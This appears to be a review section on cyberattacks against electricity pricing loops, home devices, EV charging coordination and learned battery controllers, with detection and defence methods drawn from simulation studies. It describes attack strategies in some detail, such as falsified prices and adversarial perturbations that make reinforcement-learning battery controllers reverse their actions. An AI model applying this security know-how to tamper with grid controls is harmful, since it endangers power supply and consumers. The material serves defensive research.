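The proofs approximate the supply and demand curves with straight lines around one price. This works for small changes, but an unstable price moves far from where it started. Tan and colleagues' simulations used curved demand, and one numerical example used curved supply as well. In that example, the predicted boundary still correctly separated prices that settled from prices that diverged.

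Real generators can't change their output instantly. In a year of data from New South Wales, a model of supply based on the current price alone was off by 12.6% on average, and adding the previous period's supply cut the error to about 2%. With this more realistic supply model, the one-half threshold still held in numerical tests, although Tan and colleagues could not prove it. But if suppliers have to cover every mismatch themselves, the highest safe gain drops from 1 towards 0.5. A gain of 0.5 or less was safe in both versions as long as nobody tampered with the prices.

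In *Modeling and Detection of Future Cyber-Enabled DSM Data Attacks using Supervised Learning*, Hatalis, Venkitasubramaniam and Kishore (2019) used a nonlinear model of the loop. They generated 200 simulated homes from the meter records of seven real ones and had automatic controllers adjust a share of each home's consumption in response to price. The operator's target was a total demand of 200 kilowatt-hours in every hour. Under their first pricing rule, which aimed directly at the target, average demand fell from 332 kilowatt-hours with no automation to 269 with half of consumption automated and 208 with 99% automated.

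The second rule also tried to make up for the previous hour's miss. With half of consumption automated, it lowered average demand further, to 246, but caused price spikes. With 99% automated, price and demand spiked in turn, hour after hour, even without an attack. This happens because, in the cobweb, if the demand forecast is right, the rule turns each miss into one in the opposite direction, multiplied by the automated share. Misses die out quickly when that share is 0.5, but at 0.99 they hardly shrink, and every forecasting error adds a new one.

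This supports the linear work's broad conclusion that stability depends on how strongly consumers respond and how the operator reacts to them. Hatalis and colleagues didn't test the one-half threshold, because they studied false increases in demand rather than outdated prices. They also found that more automation made attacks more damaging but easier to detect.

### What each countermeasure costs in speed

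Tan and colleagues recommended a low gain but tested no other defences. Giraldo and colleagues proposed five in 2014 and revised them in *Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (2016). They used the same kind of market model, scaled to a million simulated households, and updated the price every half-hour.

**Controller settings.** A lower gain makes the operator react less to each mismatch, including those caused by false prices. For a disturbance that reverses at every update, the loop multiplies the direct effect on the mismatch by 1 ÷ (1 − η), which is 5 at a gain of 0.8 and about 1.1 at a gain of 0.1. But a lower gain also corrects price errors and slow disturbances more slowly. At 0.1, each update removes only a fifth of a price error, so removing 90% of it takes eleven updates, or five and a half hours. At 0.5 it takes one update. Giraldo and colleagues thought slower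 prices might even suit consumers, who could plan around them, which is reasonable on a normal day but less so when a power station fails and the price must rise at once.

**Update interval.** A price that changes every half-hour can't carry a disturbance that changes every five minutes, so a longer interval between updates rules out the fastest disturbances. It also delays genuine price changes and makes the robust controller described below estimate disturbances less accurately, because more can happen between updates. Giraldo and colleagues listed the interval as a countermeasure but reported no simulation that varied it, so its value is largely theoretical.

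**Smoothing the price signal.** A low-pass filter lets slow changes in the price through and removes fast ones. Giraldo and colleagues proposed putting one in every device that receives prices, and an identical one where the operator calculates them. They didn't specify the filter's design, but a simple version shows the drawback. Suppose a device gives the newest price a weight of one quarter and its previous smoothed price a weight of three quarters. If the true price jumps from 50 to 450 dollars, the device acts on a price of 150 after the first update and only 323 after the fourth. A home battery would miss much of a short price peak, whether real or false. A steady false price would still get through in full after a delay.

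**Robust control.** The operator can also estimate the disturbance and correct for it. From its model of the market, it calculates what the mismatch should have been after the last price. It compares this with the mismatch that occurred, treats the difference as the effect of a disturbance, d̂, and adjusts the next price:

corrected price = normal price − d̂ ÷ (s′ + |w′|)

If d̂ is a surplus of 100 megawatts and the two responses add up to 50 megawatts per dollar, the price falls by 2 dollars. The operator doesn't need to know how many customers have received false prices, because d̂ estimates their combined effect. But the estimate always describes the past, so if the disturbance has reversed by the time the correction arrives, the correction adds to it. In the 2016 example, robust control reduced the effect of disturbances that took longer than about three hours to repeat and increased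 the effect of faster ones.

In 2014, Giraldo and colleagues dealt with this by combining robust control with the filter, so that only slow disturbances remained. They considered the combination the best protection and expected little loss of performance in normal operation, but noted that more realistic tests were needed. The 2016 version drops both the filter and the update interval from its list of countermeasures. Instead, it proposes that the operator estimate how fast the disturbance is changing, and switch off the correction or lower the gain when it changes too fast. This avoids slowing price changes for every customer on ordinary days, but it relies on an estimate that takes time to form.

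**Anomaly detection.** The fifth defence uses the same estimate to raise an alarm. The detector, known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up small deviations that would not be suspicious one at a time:

S(next) = max(0, S + r − α)

Here r is the size of the change in d̂ since the last update, and α is an allowance for normal variation. If S passes a threshold δ, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero. In a simulation with New York demand data, half the households received slightly altered prices. With α at 0.06 and δ at 5, the detector raised an alarm after about four hours, or eight price updates. The expected time between false alarms was 150 hours, but this figure comes from a seven-day run, so it is based on about one false alarm. With δ at 0.2, the detector caught the attack almost immediately but also raised several false alarms.

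Detection does not slow the loop until someone acts on an alarm, but four hours is a long time for a loop that can start to swing within a few updates. The detector can miss a constant false offset, which changes d̂ only once and so may never bring S to the threshold. It also misses changes within the allowance α, although Giraldo and colleagues argued that such changes have little effect on the grid. The detector monitors the operator's side of the loop. Detectors that test the price a device has received work differently and belong with the discussion of attacks on homes and cars.

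The 2014 study also considered false consumption reports from smart meters. For the same number of compromised connections, these could cause a larger mismatch than false prices. Smoothing the price in each device doesn't remove false reports, but the operator's disturbance estimate covers both attacks, since both appear as a mismatch the model did not predict. Giraldo and colleagues conceded that if an attacker controlled all the prices and meter reports, the operator would have no reliable information with which to defend itself.

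### If the consumers learn

The consumers in these models follow fixed response curves. In Tan and colleagues' basic model, price-responsive demand depends only on the current price, not on earlier prices or what the household expects next. In *CPS*, Barreto, Cárdenas and colleagues criticised early work on such attacks for treating neither the consumers nor the attacker as strategic. Tan and colleagues left storage to future research.

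A learned battery controller compares the current price with the prices it expects later instead of following such a curve, so a small price change can switch it from charging to discharging. If thousands of batteries run the same policy, they may all switch at the same price, and around that price h could be far higher than any estimate from a household survey. The operator's estimate of the demand response could also go out of date overnight if a software update made a large fleet more responsive. At a gain of 0.5, the proof covers a true response of up to twice the estimate, and such an update could push the response past that limit.

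If the controllers also train on the false prices they receive, the disturbance can outlast the attack. But a controller that has learned to predict a high price after a low one could shift its consumption to counter the swing and help stabilize the loop. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly the controllers learn compared with how quickly the operator changes the price.

*Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior* (2026) relaxes parts of the old model by letting consumers respond to prices in a partly random way. Its pricing method uses live feedback from the grid and converges even when the operator's estimates of consumer sensitivity contain errors. The study confirmed this in simulations of a 37-node test network. The loop therefore depends less on a fixed curve, but an error in the operator's estimate is a different problem from a false price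 on the customer's side.

*Towards Affordable Energy* (2026) models customers who get tired of being asked to save electricity, so the same payment has a different effect over time. It provides a simulator in which a utility can train a policy for offering such payments. In *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026), the operator learns a pricing rule. Home energy systems choose the cheapest schedule their owners find acceptable, and at the end of each day the operator compares average consumption with the available renewable supply and adjusts the rule. Daily updates leave more time to check the data, but any error in a day's consumption data carries forward in the rule.

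The one-half threshold does not cover consumers that learn, and a search of public sources up to December 2026 found no study showing what share of learned controllers would have to receive outdated prices before such a loop became unstable.

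## False price and charging signals sent to homes and electric cars

A detector on the operator's side of the pricing loop raises an alarm only after demand has moved, but a home or a car can check a signal before acting on it. This is easy on a day-ahead tariff, because the device can look up the auction result. Many other signals have no public reference, such as a utility's price forecast for one neighbourhood or the numbers a charging station sends to each car. Researchers have tried to protect these signals by predicting what they should be, securing the meters where false prices would do the most harm, and using cryptography. All of their results come from simulation or tests on recorded data.

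### Comparing a price with its prediction

*Vulnerability assessment and defense technology for smart home cybersecurity considering pricing cyberattacks* (Liu, Hu and Ho, 2015) studies homes that receive two prices. The utility predicts a neighbourhood's load and sends out a guideline price for each hour of the next day, which home controllers use to schedule appliances. Customers then pay a real-time price that depends on how much the neighbourhood actually uses. A false guideline price therefore moves consumption to the wrong hours without changing the tariff. In simulations, false guideline prices cut the attacker's own bill by 34.3% and raised other households' bills by 7.9% on average. They also raised the ratio of peak to average load by 35.7%.

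The detector first predicts the guideline price with support vector regression, a method that fits a curve to past data and ignores errors smaller than a set margin. It then calculates an "impact difference", which compares the received and predicted prices and their effects. Suppose a car charges in the cheapest of three hours, and the predicted prices are 30, 20 and 24 cents. If the car receives 40, 30 and 34 cents, every price is 10 cents too high, but it still charges in the second hour. If it receives 30, 25 and 24 cents, only one price is wrong, by 5 cents, but charging moves to the third hour. A simple limit on price errors would flag the first case before the second, even though only the second changes when the car charges.

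The prediction has to account for changes in the market. *Impact assessment of net metering on smart home cyberattack detection* (2015) examined neighbourhoods where households sell surplus solar power back to the grid. These sales lower the demand the utility has to meet, so they change the genuine guideline price. In simulation, a detector that ignored the sales was 65.95% accurate, and one that modelled them was 95.14% accurate. Batteries, electric cars and new tariffs have changed demand since 2015, and a detector trained before such a change may flag the new prices as an attack.

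How much a household can lose to false prices depends on how much of its electricity use it can shift to other times. Hussain, Narayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Home Energy Management Systems*, simulated a home with eight appliances, four of them flexible, on a tariff with fixed peak and off-peak prices. False peak prices raised the home's electricity cost on a winter day by only 0.15% with one scheduling algorithm and 1.8% with another. Neither algorithm was a learned controller, and the home had no battery or electric car. The home also had little need to predict prices, because utilities publish such tariffs months in advance.

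### Weighing evidence over several days

A single odd price is weak evidence of manipulation. In *Leveraging strategic detection techniques for smart home pricing cyberattacks* (2015), Liu and colleagues added a second detector based on a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for making decisions when the true state of a system is hidden. The hidden state here is whether someone is manipulating the prices. The detector keeps a probability for each possible state, updates it with each new observation, and chooses its response by weighing present and future costs.

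As a simplified example, suppose 1% of homes receive false prices, and a daily price check raises an alarm on 60% of days with false prices and 10% of clean days. Because an alarm is six times as likely under attack, each one multiplies the odds of an attack by six. The probability of an attack is about 6% after one alarm, 27% after two, and 69% after three. A day without an alarm lowers it. An operator might ignore the first alarm and send someone to inspect the meter after the third.

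Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the alarms are independent. A week of unusual weather can make the predictor wrong every day, and three alarms with the same innocent cause provide little more evidence of an attack than one.

In simulation, the long-term detector was more than 97% accurate. It also reduced peak load and bills significantly compared with using the single-price check repeatedly. But accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so the false-alarm rate can't be worked out from it without knowing how many test cases were attacks. The false-alarm rate matters more to an aggregator, because nearly all its days are clean. If a detector wrongly flagged 3% of clean days, one home would get about 11 false alarms a year, and a fleet of 10,000 homes would get 300 a day.

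A price check also misses attacks that leave the price alone, such as false commands that switch appliances on. Korba, Tamani and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the detectors of Liu and colleagues in *Anomaly-based Framework for Detecting Power Overloading Cyberattacks in Smart Grid AMI*, and propose monitoring consumption. Their system uses decision trees to predict normal use from the time of day, type of day, month and season. It does this for each household and for the whole neighbourhood, where a rise in load shows up sooner. They tested it on data from 500 Irish customers and reported a high detection rate with few false alarms.

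This method works best where consumption is regular, but a price-responsive battery is designed to vary its consumption with the price. The Finnish price error of 2023 would probably have set off its alarms across the country, even though every household had received the official price. Consumption also changes only after devices have acted, so monitoring it is a second line of defence.

*Combating Coordinated Pricing Cyberattack and Energy Theft in Smart Home Cyber-Physical Systems* considers attacks that combine false prices with energy theft, in which a customer's meter reports too little consumption. Detectors built for only one of these miss the combination, which can do significant harm even when the price manipulation and the theft are each moderate.

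### How small deviations add up to an alarm

The cumulative-sum test, CUSUM, is a simpler way to collect evidence over time. Engineers first used such tests to monitor industrial processes, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, lists newer uses such as finding failed power lines. Giraldo and colleagues used the test on the operator's side of the loop, but a device can also apply it to the price it receives. The deviation r is the predicted price minus the received price. Each hour the running sum S changes by r minus the allowance α, but it never drops below zero. In this example α is 2 cents, the alarm threshold δ is 5, and the false prices start in hour 4.

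| Hour | Cents below prediction (r) | Running sum (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 (alarm) |

No single price is more than 4 cents off, so a 5-cent limit on individual prices would never trigger. Ordinary errors go in both directions, so the sum keeps returning to zero, but the false prices raise it every hour. A second sum, with the sign of r reversed, detects prices that are too high.

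If the deviation is steady at d cents, the alarm takes about δ ÷ (d − α) readings. At 3.5 cents, it comes at the fourth reading, and doubling the threshold to 10 delays it to the seventh. The higher threshold also reduces false alarms, so an operator has to balance false alarms against delay. *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data* (2026) measured this trade-off when using market prices to detect power-line outages, not attacks. Across 1,000 demand patterns, the settings with the fewest false alarms had a median delay of 7.7 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for the most sensitive setting. Even 1.3 hours is too slow for a false price that lasts one hour, so a device also needs a limit on individual prices.

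The outage study suggests choosing the threshold by testing it on known outages, but operators have no comparable record of attacks on home controllers. The study also found it easier to detect a change than to identify its cause, with the test picking the right outage in at most 78.7% of cases. An alarm on a home's price likewise doesn't establish that there was an attack, because a failed line changes prices too.

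Testing the price directly has an advantage over the operator's version. A constant false offset changes the operator's disturbance estimate only once, but it separates the received price from the predicted one at every reading, so the sum keeps growing. This works only if the predictor is trained on trustworthy prices. If it retrains on whatever prices the device receives, its predictions will gradually shift to include the false offset. Training on the prices from the customer's final bill would avoid this but would add a delay.

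Deviations within the allowance never raise an alarm, but they do limited harm. If the prediction is accurate and the allowance is 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in each direction, they can only reverse the order of hours whose true prices differ by 4 cents or less. A household that shifts 10 kilowatt-hours a day would lose at most 40 cents a day.

### Choosing which meters to protect

A utility with a limited budget can't secure every meter at once. *Securing demand–response in smart grids against false pricing attacks* (Tang, Guerrero and Zio, 2024) models this problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker lowers the prices that some customers receive, and the defender chooses which customers' meters to protect, for example by updating their security software remotely or sending staff to check them. The players move at the same time, and neither knows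 how customers will respond to prices.

The game uses the IEEE 34-node test feeder, a standard model of a local power network, here with 33 customers. Customers plan their electricity use from real day-ahead prices and may change it when the real-time price differs. If false low prices raise demand so much that lines would overload, the operator cuts off some customers' supply. The cost of that lost supply is the attacker's reward and the defender's penalty.

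Both players learn by reinforcement learning, using a table Q like the one Wang and Zhang used for their battery. Each entry now depends on the state of the grid s, the attacker's choice a and the defender's choice d. The defender looks for the probabilities π(d) that make the worst case as mild as possible:

min over π of max over a of Σ π(d) × Q(s, a, d)

The sum runs over all the defender's choices. Assigning probabilities to these choices can reduce the expected loss. Suppose false prices would cause a loss of 3 units of supply in one street and 1 in another, and the defender can protect only one street. If it always protects the more vulnerable street, the attacker targets the other and causes a loss of 1. If it protects the more vulnerable street three-quarters of the time and the other the rest of the time, the expected loss is 0.75 wherever the attacker strikes.

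Without any defence, attacks on 2 customers left 0.31% of demand unserved, and attacks on 16 left 1.96% unserved. Protecting a single customer cut unserved demand from 0.38% to about 0.17% when the attacker could reach 4 customers, and from 1.96% to 1.2% when it could reach 16. The reduction in the 16-customer case is 39%, although Tang and colleagues put the overall reduction at 50–70%. Protecting 4 customers against an attack on 16 cut unserved demand by 59%, to 0.8%. When the defender had far more resources than the attacker, the operator did not have to cut off anyone. The best defences concentrated on a small group of customers, even when the defender had fewer resources than the attacker.

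These results support securing some meters before others, but the percentages depend on generous assumptions. In the model, a protected meter is perfectly safe, and the attacker can choose only groups of neighbouring customers. The power-flow calculation is a fast approximation that leaves out voltage, which false prices can also disturb. A utility can randomize inspections by sending staff to different streets each week, but it can't keep moving installed security hardware. The model also covers only attackers who want to disrupt the supply. An attacker who wants a lower bill would choose differently, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

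This kind of protection does not help an unprotected home check whether today's price is genuine. Feedback through the next genuine price helps a little, because an attacker would have to keep intervening to maintain the effect.

### Why a falsified charging calculation still converges

Cars have far more flexible demand than the appliances in Hussain and colleagues' home, and a charging station may coordinate more than a hundred of them. Islam, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination*, study a method called ADMM, short for alternating direction method of multipliers, which lets each car calculate its own schedule for the next day. In every round the operator sends all the cars the same signal v for each hour t:

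v(t) = [z(t) − S(t)] ÷ N − λ(t) ÷ ρ

Here z is the charging load the operator plans for, S is the sum of the cars' current schedules, N is the number of cars, λ is the price, and ρ is a constant that controls how far the schedules move in one round. Each car adjusts its schedule and sends it back, and the operator updates the plan and the price. Once the schedules add up to the plan, the first term is zero and the signal is the price, rescaled and with its sign reversed.

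The operator stops when two numbers are close to zero: the gap between S and z, and the change in the schedules since the last round. Islam and colleagues proved that both numbers still shrink to zero when some cars receive a signal with a fixed error δ. In each round, a car minimises its own costs plus a penalty, (ρ/2) × ‖x − x_old − v‖², for deviating from the signalled schedule x_old + v. If v contains the error δ, expanding the square gives the original penalty plus the term −ρδ·x, which has the same form as a preference for charging at certain hours. ADMM converges for any mathematically well-behaved owner preferences, so it converges here too.

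To the operator, a deceived car therefore looks just like a car whose owner prefers to charge in the evening. Suppose electricity costs 30 cents in the evening and 20 at night, but one car's signal implies an evening price of 15. The car schedules its charging for the evening in every round, and its schedule stops changing. The operator correctly includes the car's load in the total, but the owner pays 30 cents instead of 20.

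Islam and colleagues simulated this with real charging records, Californian load data and a commercial tariff. For a day with 142 cars, they looked at an operator that favours some customers over others and an outsider who alters messages on their way to the cars. The cost changes in the table are annual estimates scaled up from that day.

| Undefended result | Biased operator, 10 cars affected | Outside attacker, 40 cars affected |
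|---|---|---|
| Cost for the cars harmed | +132.7% | +57.6% |
| Cost for the cars favoured | −49.3% | none favoured |
| Peak load | −1.7% | +5.8% |
| Grid cost | −0.2% | +15.8% |
| Rounds to converge (normally 115) | 106 | 167 |

The biased operator did not detectably change the totals, because the favoured and harmed cars largely swapped charging hours. The outside attacker raised the peak, but the published price rose visibly in only one hour, by 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The number of rounds is also a poor warning sign, because across a year of normal days the typical number ranged from about 45 for 30 cars to about 170 for 170 cars, and it varied between fleets of the same size.

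### A certificate that needs many signers

The usual way to authenticate a message is with a digital signature. The sender computes a short code from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a digit of the price, the check fails. But an old price keeps its valid signature, so a device could still accept it unless the signed message also includes the hour it applies to. Signatures also do not stop an operator from signing two different prices for the same hour and sending them to different cars. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this either, and it does not protect a message from an intermediary that decrypts and forwards it.

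Islam and colleagues solve this with a threshold signature, which requires a minimum number of independent signers to act together. The signers can be the software of the participating cars, or a small committee that might include the grid operator, an aggregator and an auditor. An enrolment authority outside the operator's control publishes the list of signers, for example once a month, so that the operator can't add fake signers.

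The signers then create a key that none of them holds in full. Each signer's share is a point on a curve, and the key is the curve's value at zero. Just as two points fix a straight line, P points fix a curve of degree P − 1, so any P signers can sign together but fewer can't. Each signer applies its share to a coded form of the message without revealing the share, and the operator combines the results into one signature.

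Every round of the charging calculation then has five steps:

1. The operator signs its proposed signal, with the session and round number, and sends it to the signers.
2. Each honest signer checks the operator's signature and the numbers, and signs only the first valid proposal it receives for that round.
3. The operator combines P of these partial signatures into a certificate.
4. It sends the signal and certificate to every car. A car rejects a signal if the certificate is invalid, belongs to another round or arrives too late.
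5. Each car signs and returns its schedule. The operator recalculates what the car should have sent, and if the two don't match, it fixes the car at its last accepted schedule for the rest of the session.

The minimum number of signers has to satisfy

(n + f) ÷ 2 < P ≤ n − f − d

where n is the number of signers, f is the largest number that may be dishonest, and d is the largest number of honest ones that may be unavailable. With 50 signers, of whom up to 10 may be dishonest and 9 unavailable, P is 31. Two groups of 31 out of 50 must have at least 12 members in common, and at most 10 of those can be dishonest. At least two honest signers would therefore have to sign both versions of a signal, which they refuse to do. A committee of four can tolerate one dishonest member if three have to sign.

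Unlike a price predictor, this check does not depend on how plausible the false signal looks. In simulated attacks affecting 10 and 40 cars, every affected car rejected the signal in the first falsified round, and no car raised an alarm on the day without an attack. The proof that there are no false alarms assumes that all messages arrive on time and that no more than d honest signers are missing, so a network failure could trigger an alarm without an attack.

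### Charging after a rejected signal

A car that rejects its signal still has to charge, so it switches to a price forecast from a learned model. The signers have certified the model and the data it uses in advance. The car calculates the cheapest schedule for that forecast, with a penalty for moving too far from its last accepted schedule, and follows the result for the rest of the session. Because the car needs a fixed amount of energy, only forecast errors that vary from hour to hour can change the schedule. A forecast that is 5 cents too high in every hour has no effect. Islam and colleagues therefore chose the model by the gap between its largest and smallest error while a car is parked. The best model's gap averaged 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 13.3 for historical average prices.

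The forecast also has to predict when the station will be full. If many cars fall back on a forecast that misses the busy hours, they all schedule charging when the station has no spare capacity, and the calculation can't converge. With 70% of cars under attack, the calculation still converged in 97.8% of simulated runs using the learned forecast, compared with 58.9% using historical averages. In the one-day example, the defence kept every group's cost within 2.6% of normal.

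This fallback adds a learned component that an attacker could poison. The signers check the model's errors on certified past sessions before approving it. This check should expose a forecaster that is inaccurate overall, but not one with a backdoor.

### The cost and the gaps

For 142 cars, certification doubled the number of messages per round from 284 to 568 and increased the data from 54.5 to 102.5 kilobytes. If the cars had checked each other's messages directly, they would have needed 40,470 messages. A certified round took 15.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.021 milliseconds without protection, and most of that time went into combining 95 partial signatures. The whole calculation finished in less than two seconds. With 1,000 cars, a round took 164.7 milliseconds, so a session of a few hundred rounds would take less than a minute. These times leave out network delays, and each round needs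 an extra exchange of messages with the signers, but neither is a problem for a schedule drawn up the day before.

Setting up the organisation behind it may be harder than the computing. Someone has to run the enrolment authority, and enough signers have to be honest and online. If too few respond, no certificate forms and the cars fall back on forecasts. An attacker who blocks messages can still force cars off the coordinated schedule, although the simulated cost is small. A car can also declare false charging needs, but it then has to charge and pay according to them.

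The largest gap is a signal falsified identically for every car. Islam and colleagues exclude this case because it can't favour some cars over others, but it could still raise everyone's costs or push the whole fleet into the evening peak. The signers would certify it because they check who sent the signal and which round it belongs to, not whether the numbers are right. An auditor who signs the results could close part of this gap by recalculating the final price before approving it. In the model, unless the station is full or idle, this requires only the tariff, the planned load and a known charge for stress on the grid. The check would not catch false load or tariff data.

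### Which check for which threat

A valid signature confirms who sent a price but doesn't show that the price is correct. For example, the false Finnish price of November 2023 came from the real exchange, so it would have passed any test of its origin.

| Threat | Most suitable check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A false copy of a published price | Comparison with the published price, or a digital signature that covers the delivery hour | An error in the published price itself |
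| A small, lasting change in a local price | Prediction with CUSUM | Changes within the allowance, and brief ones |
| Different signals to different cars | Threshold certificate | The same false signal sent to all |
| The same false signal to everyone | Prediction, or recalculation by an auditor | False input data |
| More vulnerable meters than the budget covers | Protection chosen with the game model | Attacks on unprotected meters |
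| False switching commands | Monitoring of consumption | Harm done before the alarm |

The device should also respond differently to each kind of alarm. When a certificate fails, a car can safely reject the signal, because the fallback does little harm even if the cause is only a network fault. A mismatch with a prediction is a weaker reason to override a price, as the Finnish and German errors showed. In that case, the device should request the price again through another channel and report the mismatch to the aggregator, which can check whether other homes received the same price.

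## Altered readings fed to a learned battery controller

A learned battery controller also acts on readings such as the house's consumption and the battery's charge, which, unlike prices, usually can't be checked against a published figure. In *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2021) described their simulations as the first study of how small input changes affect learned demand response. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al Mallah (2024) measured the damage again and also examined whether an operator could notice the changes. They knew of no earlier work that had tested this on a simulated energy system with real recorded data. Broda-Milian's master's thesis, *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), describes the same experiments in more detail.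 All of these results come from simulation.

### One house, one battery, one year

The experiments use the second version of CityLearn, a simulator for learned demand response. Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2025) later described this version in *CityLearn v2*. The simulator replays recorded weather, consumption and solar output from a Californian study of homes with solar panels. The controller operates a single house's battery in hourly steps, and each run covers a year.

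Every hour the controller receives 31 numbers. Six encode the time and date, and 17 cover the grid's carbon emissions and the weather, both current and as forecast for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The other eight are the house's consumption, its solar output, the battery's charge, the net amount drawn from the grid, the current electricity price, and price forecasts for the same three times.

Although the controller reads the price, its reward depends only on how much electricity the house draws from the grid. A false price can therefore mislead it only to the extent that it learned to use the price as a clue to something else, such as the time of day. The study altered the price together with other readings, so its results don't isolate the effect of a false price. A controller that earns its reward from trading, like Wang and Zhang's, would probably depend more on the price.

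Broda-Milian and colleagues compared two main kinds of controller. One, trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), chooses from 20 fixed actions, while the other, trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), can choose any value in a continuous range. Each action is a share of the battery's capacity, so 0.25 charges a quarter of the battery in the next hour and −0.10 discharges a tenth. Both controllers trained on 500 runs through the year and performed about equally well afterwards.

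With E as the net electricity drawn in hour h, the main measures of harm are:

- consumption = sum of max(0, E(h)) over the year
- daily peak = average of each day's highest E(h)
- ramping = sum of |E(h) − E(h−1)| over the year

CityLearn divides each result by the result for the same house without a battery, so a consumption of 0.88 means that the battery cut purchases from the grid by 12%. Harm from an attack appears as a rise in these ratios. Broda-Milian and colleagues consider consumption the most important measure for the grid, followed by peaks.

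### Many changed actions, little extra consumption

The first two attacks altered the readings just enough to make the 20-action controller choose any other action. The first succeeded in about 99% of hours and the second in about 100%. A third attack forced the action that would do the most damage.

| Readings | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
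| Altered to change the action, first attack | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Altered to change the action, second attack | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Altered to force the worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

Even with nearly every action wrong, the battery reduced the house's consumption, because the wrong actions were on average only two or three steps out of 20 away from the right ones. Suppose a house uses 2 kilowatt-hours in an evening hour and the battery should supply 1.5 of them. If it supplies only 1.2, the house buys 0.8 kilowatt-hours rather than 0.5. If it charges by 1.5 instead of discharging, the house buys 3.5. According to Broda-Milian, the first two attacks reversed the battery's direction in only 6.4% and 7.5% of hours.

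The third attack made the battery alternate between large charges and large discharges, which also roughly tripled the electricity cost. Part of the increase is probably because CityLearn's measure of consumption counts every purchase but doesn't subtract electricity that flows back to the grid. The attack was also easy to see, because the most distorted reading in an average hour was off by 29% of its normal range, compared with 3–5% in the first two attacks, and the temperature reading was wrong by several degrees every hour.

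Broda-Milian and colleagues then compared alterations designed to reverse the direction with alterations of the same maximum size that were not designed to do so.

| Controller and attack | Hours reversed | Consumption | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 actions, no particular aim | 4.2% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 20 actions, aimed at reversal | 26.1% | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Continuous, no particular aim | 27% | 1.02 | 1.11 |
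| Continuous, aimed at reversal | 95.7% | 1.24 | 1.93 |

Consumption rises with the share of reversed hours, whichever controller runs the battery. The size of the action also matters. Reversing 95.7% of hours raised consumption to 1.24, compared with 3.27 from forcing extreme actions. An operator testing a controller should therefore record how often it charges when it should discharge, and by how much, because the share of changed actions is a poor measure of the damage.

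When an attack changes a battery controller's decision, the new action may be only slightly wrong. Broda-Milian points out that this isn't possible for a water heater or car charger that can only be on or off. Every changed decision reverses the action, so the same attack success rate would do much more harm.

Random errors in the readings are a poor test of a controller's weakness. They had to be almost ten times as large as deliberate alterations to change as many actions, and they did not significantly affect consumption at any size tested. An engineer who tested this controller with ordinary sensor noise would have concluded that it was safe.

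### Impossible values, contradictions and jumps

The simplest sign of tampering is an impossible value, such as negative sunlight. When every altered reading had to stay within its normal range, the attack did more than a third less harm, so a simple range check limits an attacker considerably. Even the best-hidden attack produced small spikes in the sunlight readings at night, which a rule based on the time of day would catch.

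Such checks need to use physical units. CityLearn rescales most readings to run from 0 to 1, but it scales solar output so badly that the real values never exceed 0.004. A change of 0.03 on this scale moves the temperature by 0.8 °C, which is plausible. The same change moves solar output by 26 kilowatt-hours in one hour, about seven times the most the panels ever produced. A check that only tested whether the rescaled number lay between 0 and 1 would accept the altered solar reading.

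Readings can also contradict each other, because the controller receives a forecast and, hours later, the actual reading for the same time. If an attacker shifts the forecast up and the later reading down, the gap between them grows by the sum of both changes. In the best-hidden attack, the average gap grew by 0.75 °C for temperature, 2.6 percentage points for humidity and 0.65 cents per kilowatt-hour for the price. The largest increases were about twice these averages or more.

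Weather forecasts are often wrong by that much, so the first two gaps are weak evidence of altered readings. The price gap is more useful on a day-ahead tariff, where the two prices should match exactly once the auction has cleared. Broda-Milian suggests treating a fall in forecast accuracy as a warning when the controller's performance falls at the same time.

An operator could add an energy balance, much like the grid's standard check for bad data:

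net consumption = house consumption − solar output + battery charging

If a house uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours, its panels produce 0.5 and the battery takes in 1.0, the meter should show 1.7. A reading of 2.1 means at least one of the four numbers is wrong. The battery's charge should also be consistent with the last command, allowing for losses. The experiments included neither check, and an attacker who altered all the related readings consistently would pass both.

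The third signature is larger jumps between consecutive readings. The attacks altered each hour's reading without regard to the hour before. Suppose the true temperatures are 18.0, 18.4 and 18.9 °C and the controller receives 18.6, 17.9 and 19.5 °C. No reading is off by more than 0.6 °C, but the jumps have grown from 0.4 and 0.5 °C to 0.7 and 1.6 °C. The average reading barely changes because the increases and decreases cancel out, so the operator has to look at the absolute size of each jump.

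| Reading | Average jump compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Net consumption | 1.50 times |
| Temperature | 1.49 times |
| Carbon emissions of the grid | 1.47 times |
| Price | 1.20 times |
| Humidity | 1.20 times |
| Sunlight | 1.09 times |
| House consumption | 1.09 times |
| Battery charge | 1.07 times |

These figures come from the best-hidden attack on the continuous controller. The battery's wrong actions cause some of the increase in net consumption, carbon emissions and battery charge, so that part would appear even if the sensors for those readings were sound.

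Average jumps differ clearly between altered and unaltered data, but 97.6% of the jumps in this attack lay within the range that also occurs in unaltered data. A fixed limit at the edge of that range would catch only the remaining 2.4%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the limit comes from unaltered data for the same year. A real operator would have to set it from earlier years, and the first severe storm might cause genuine jumps that exceed it.

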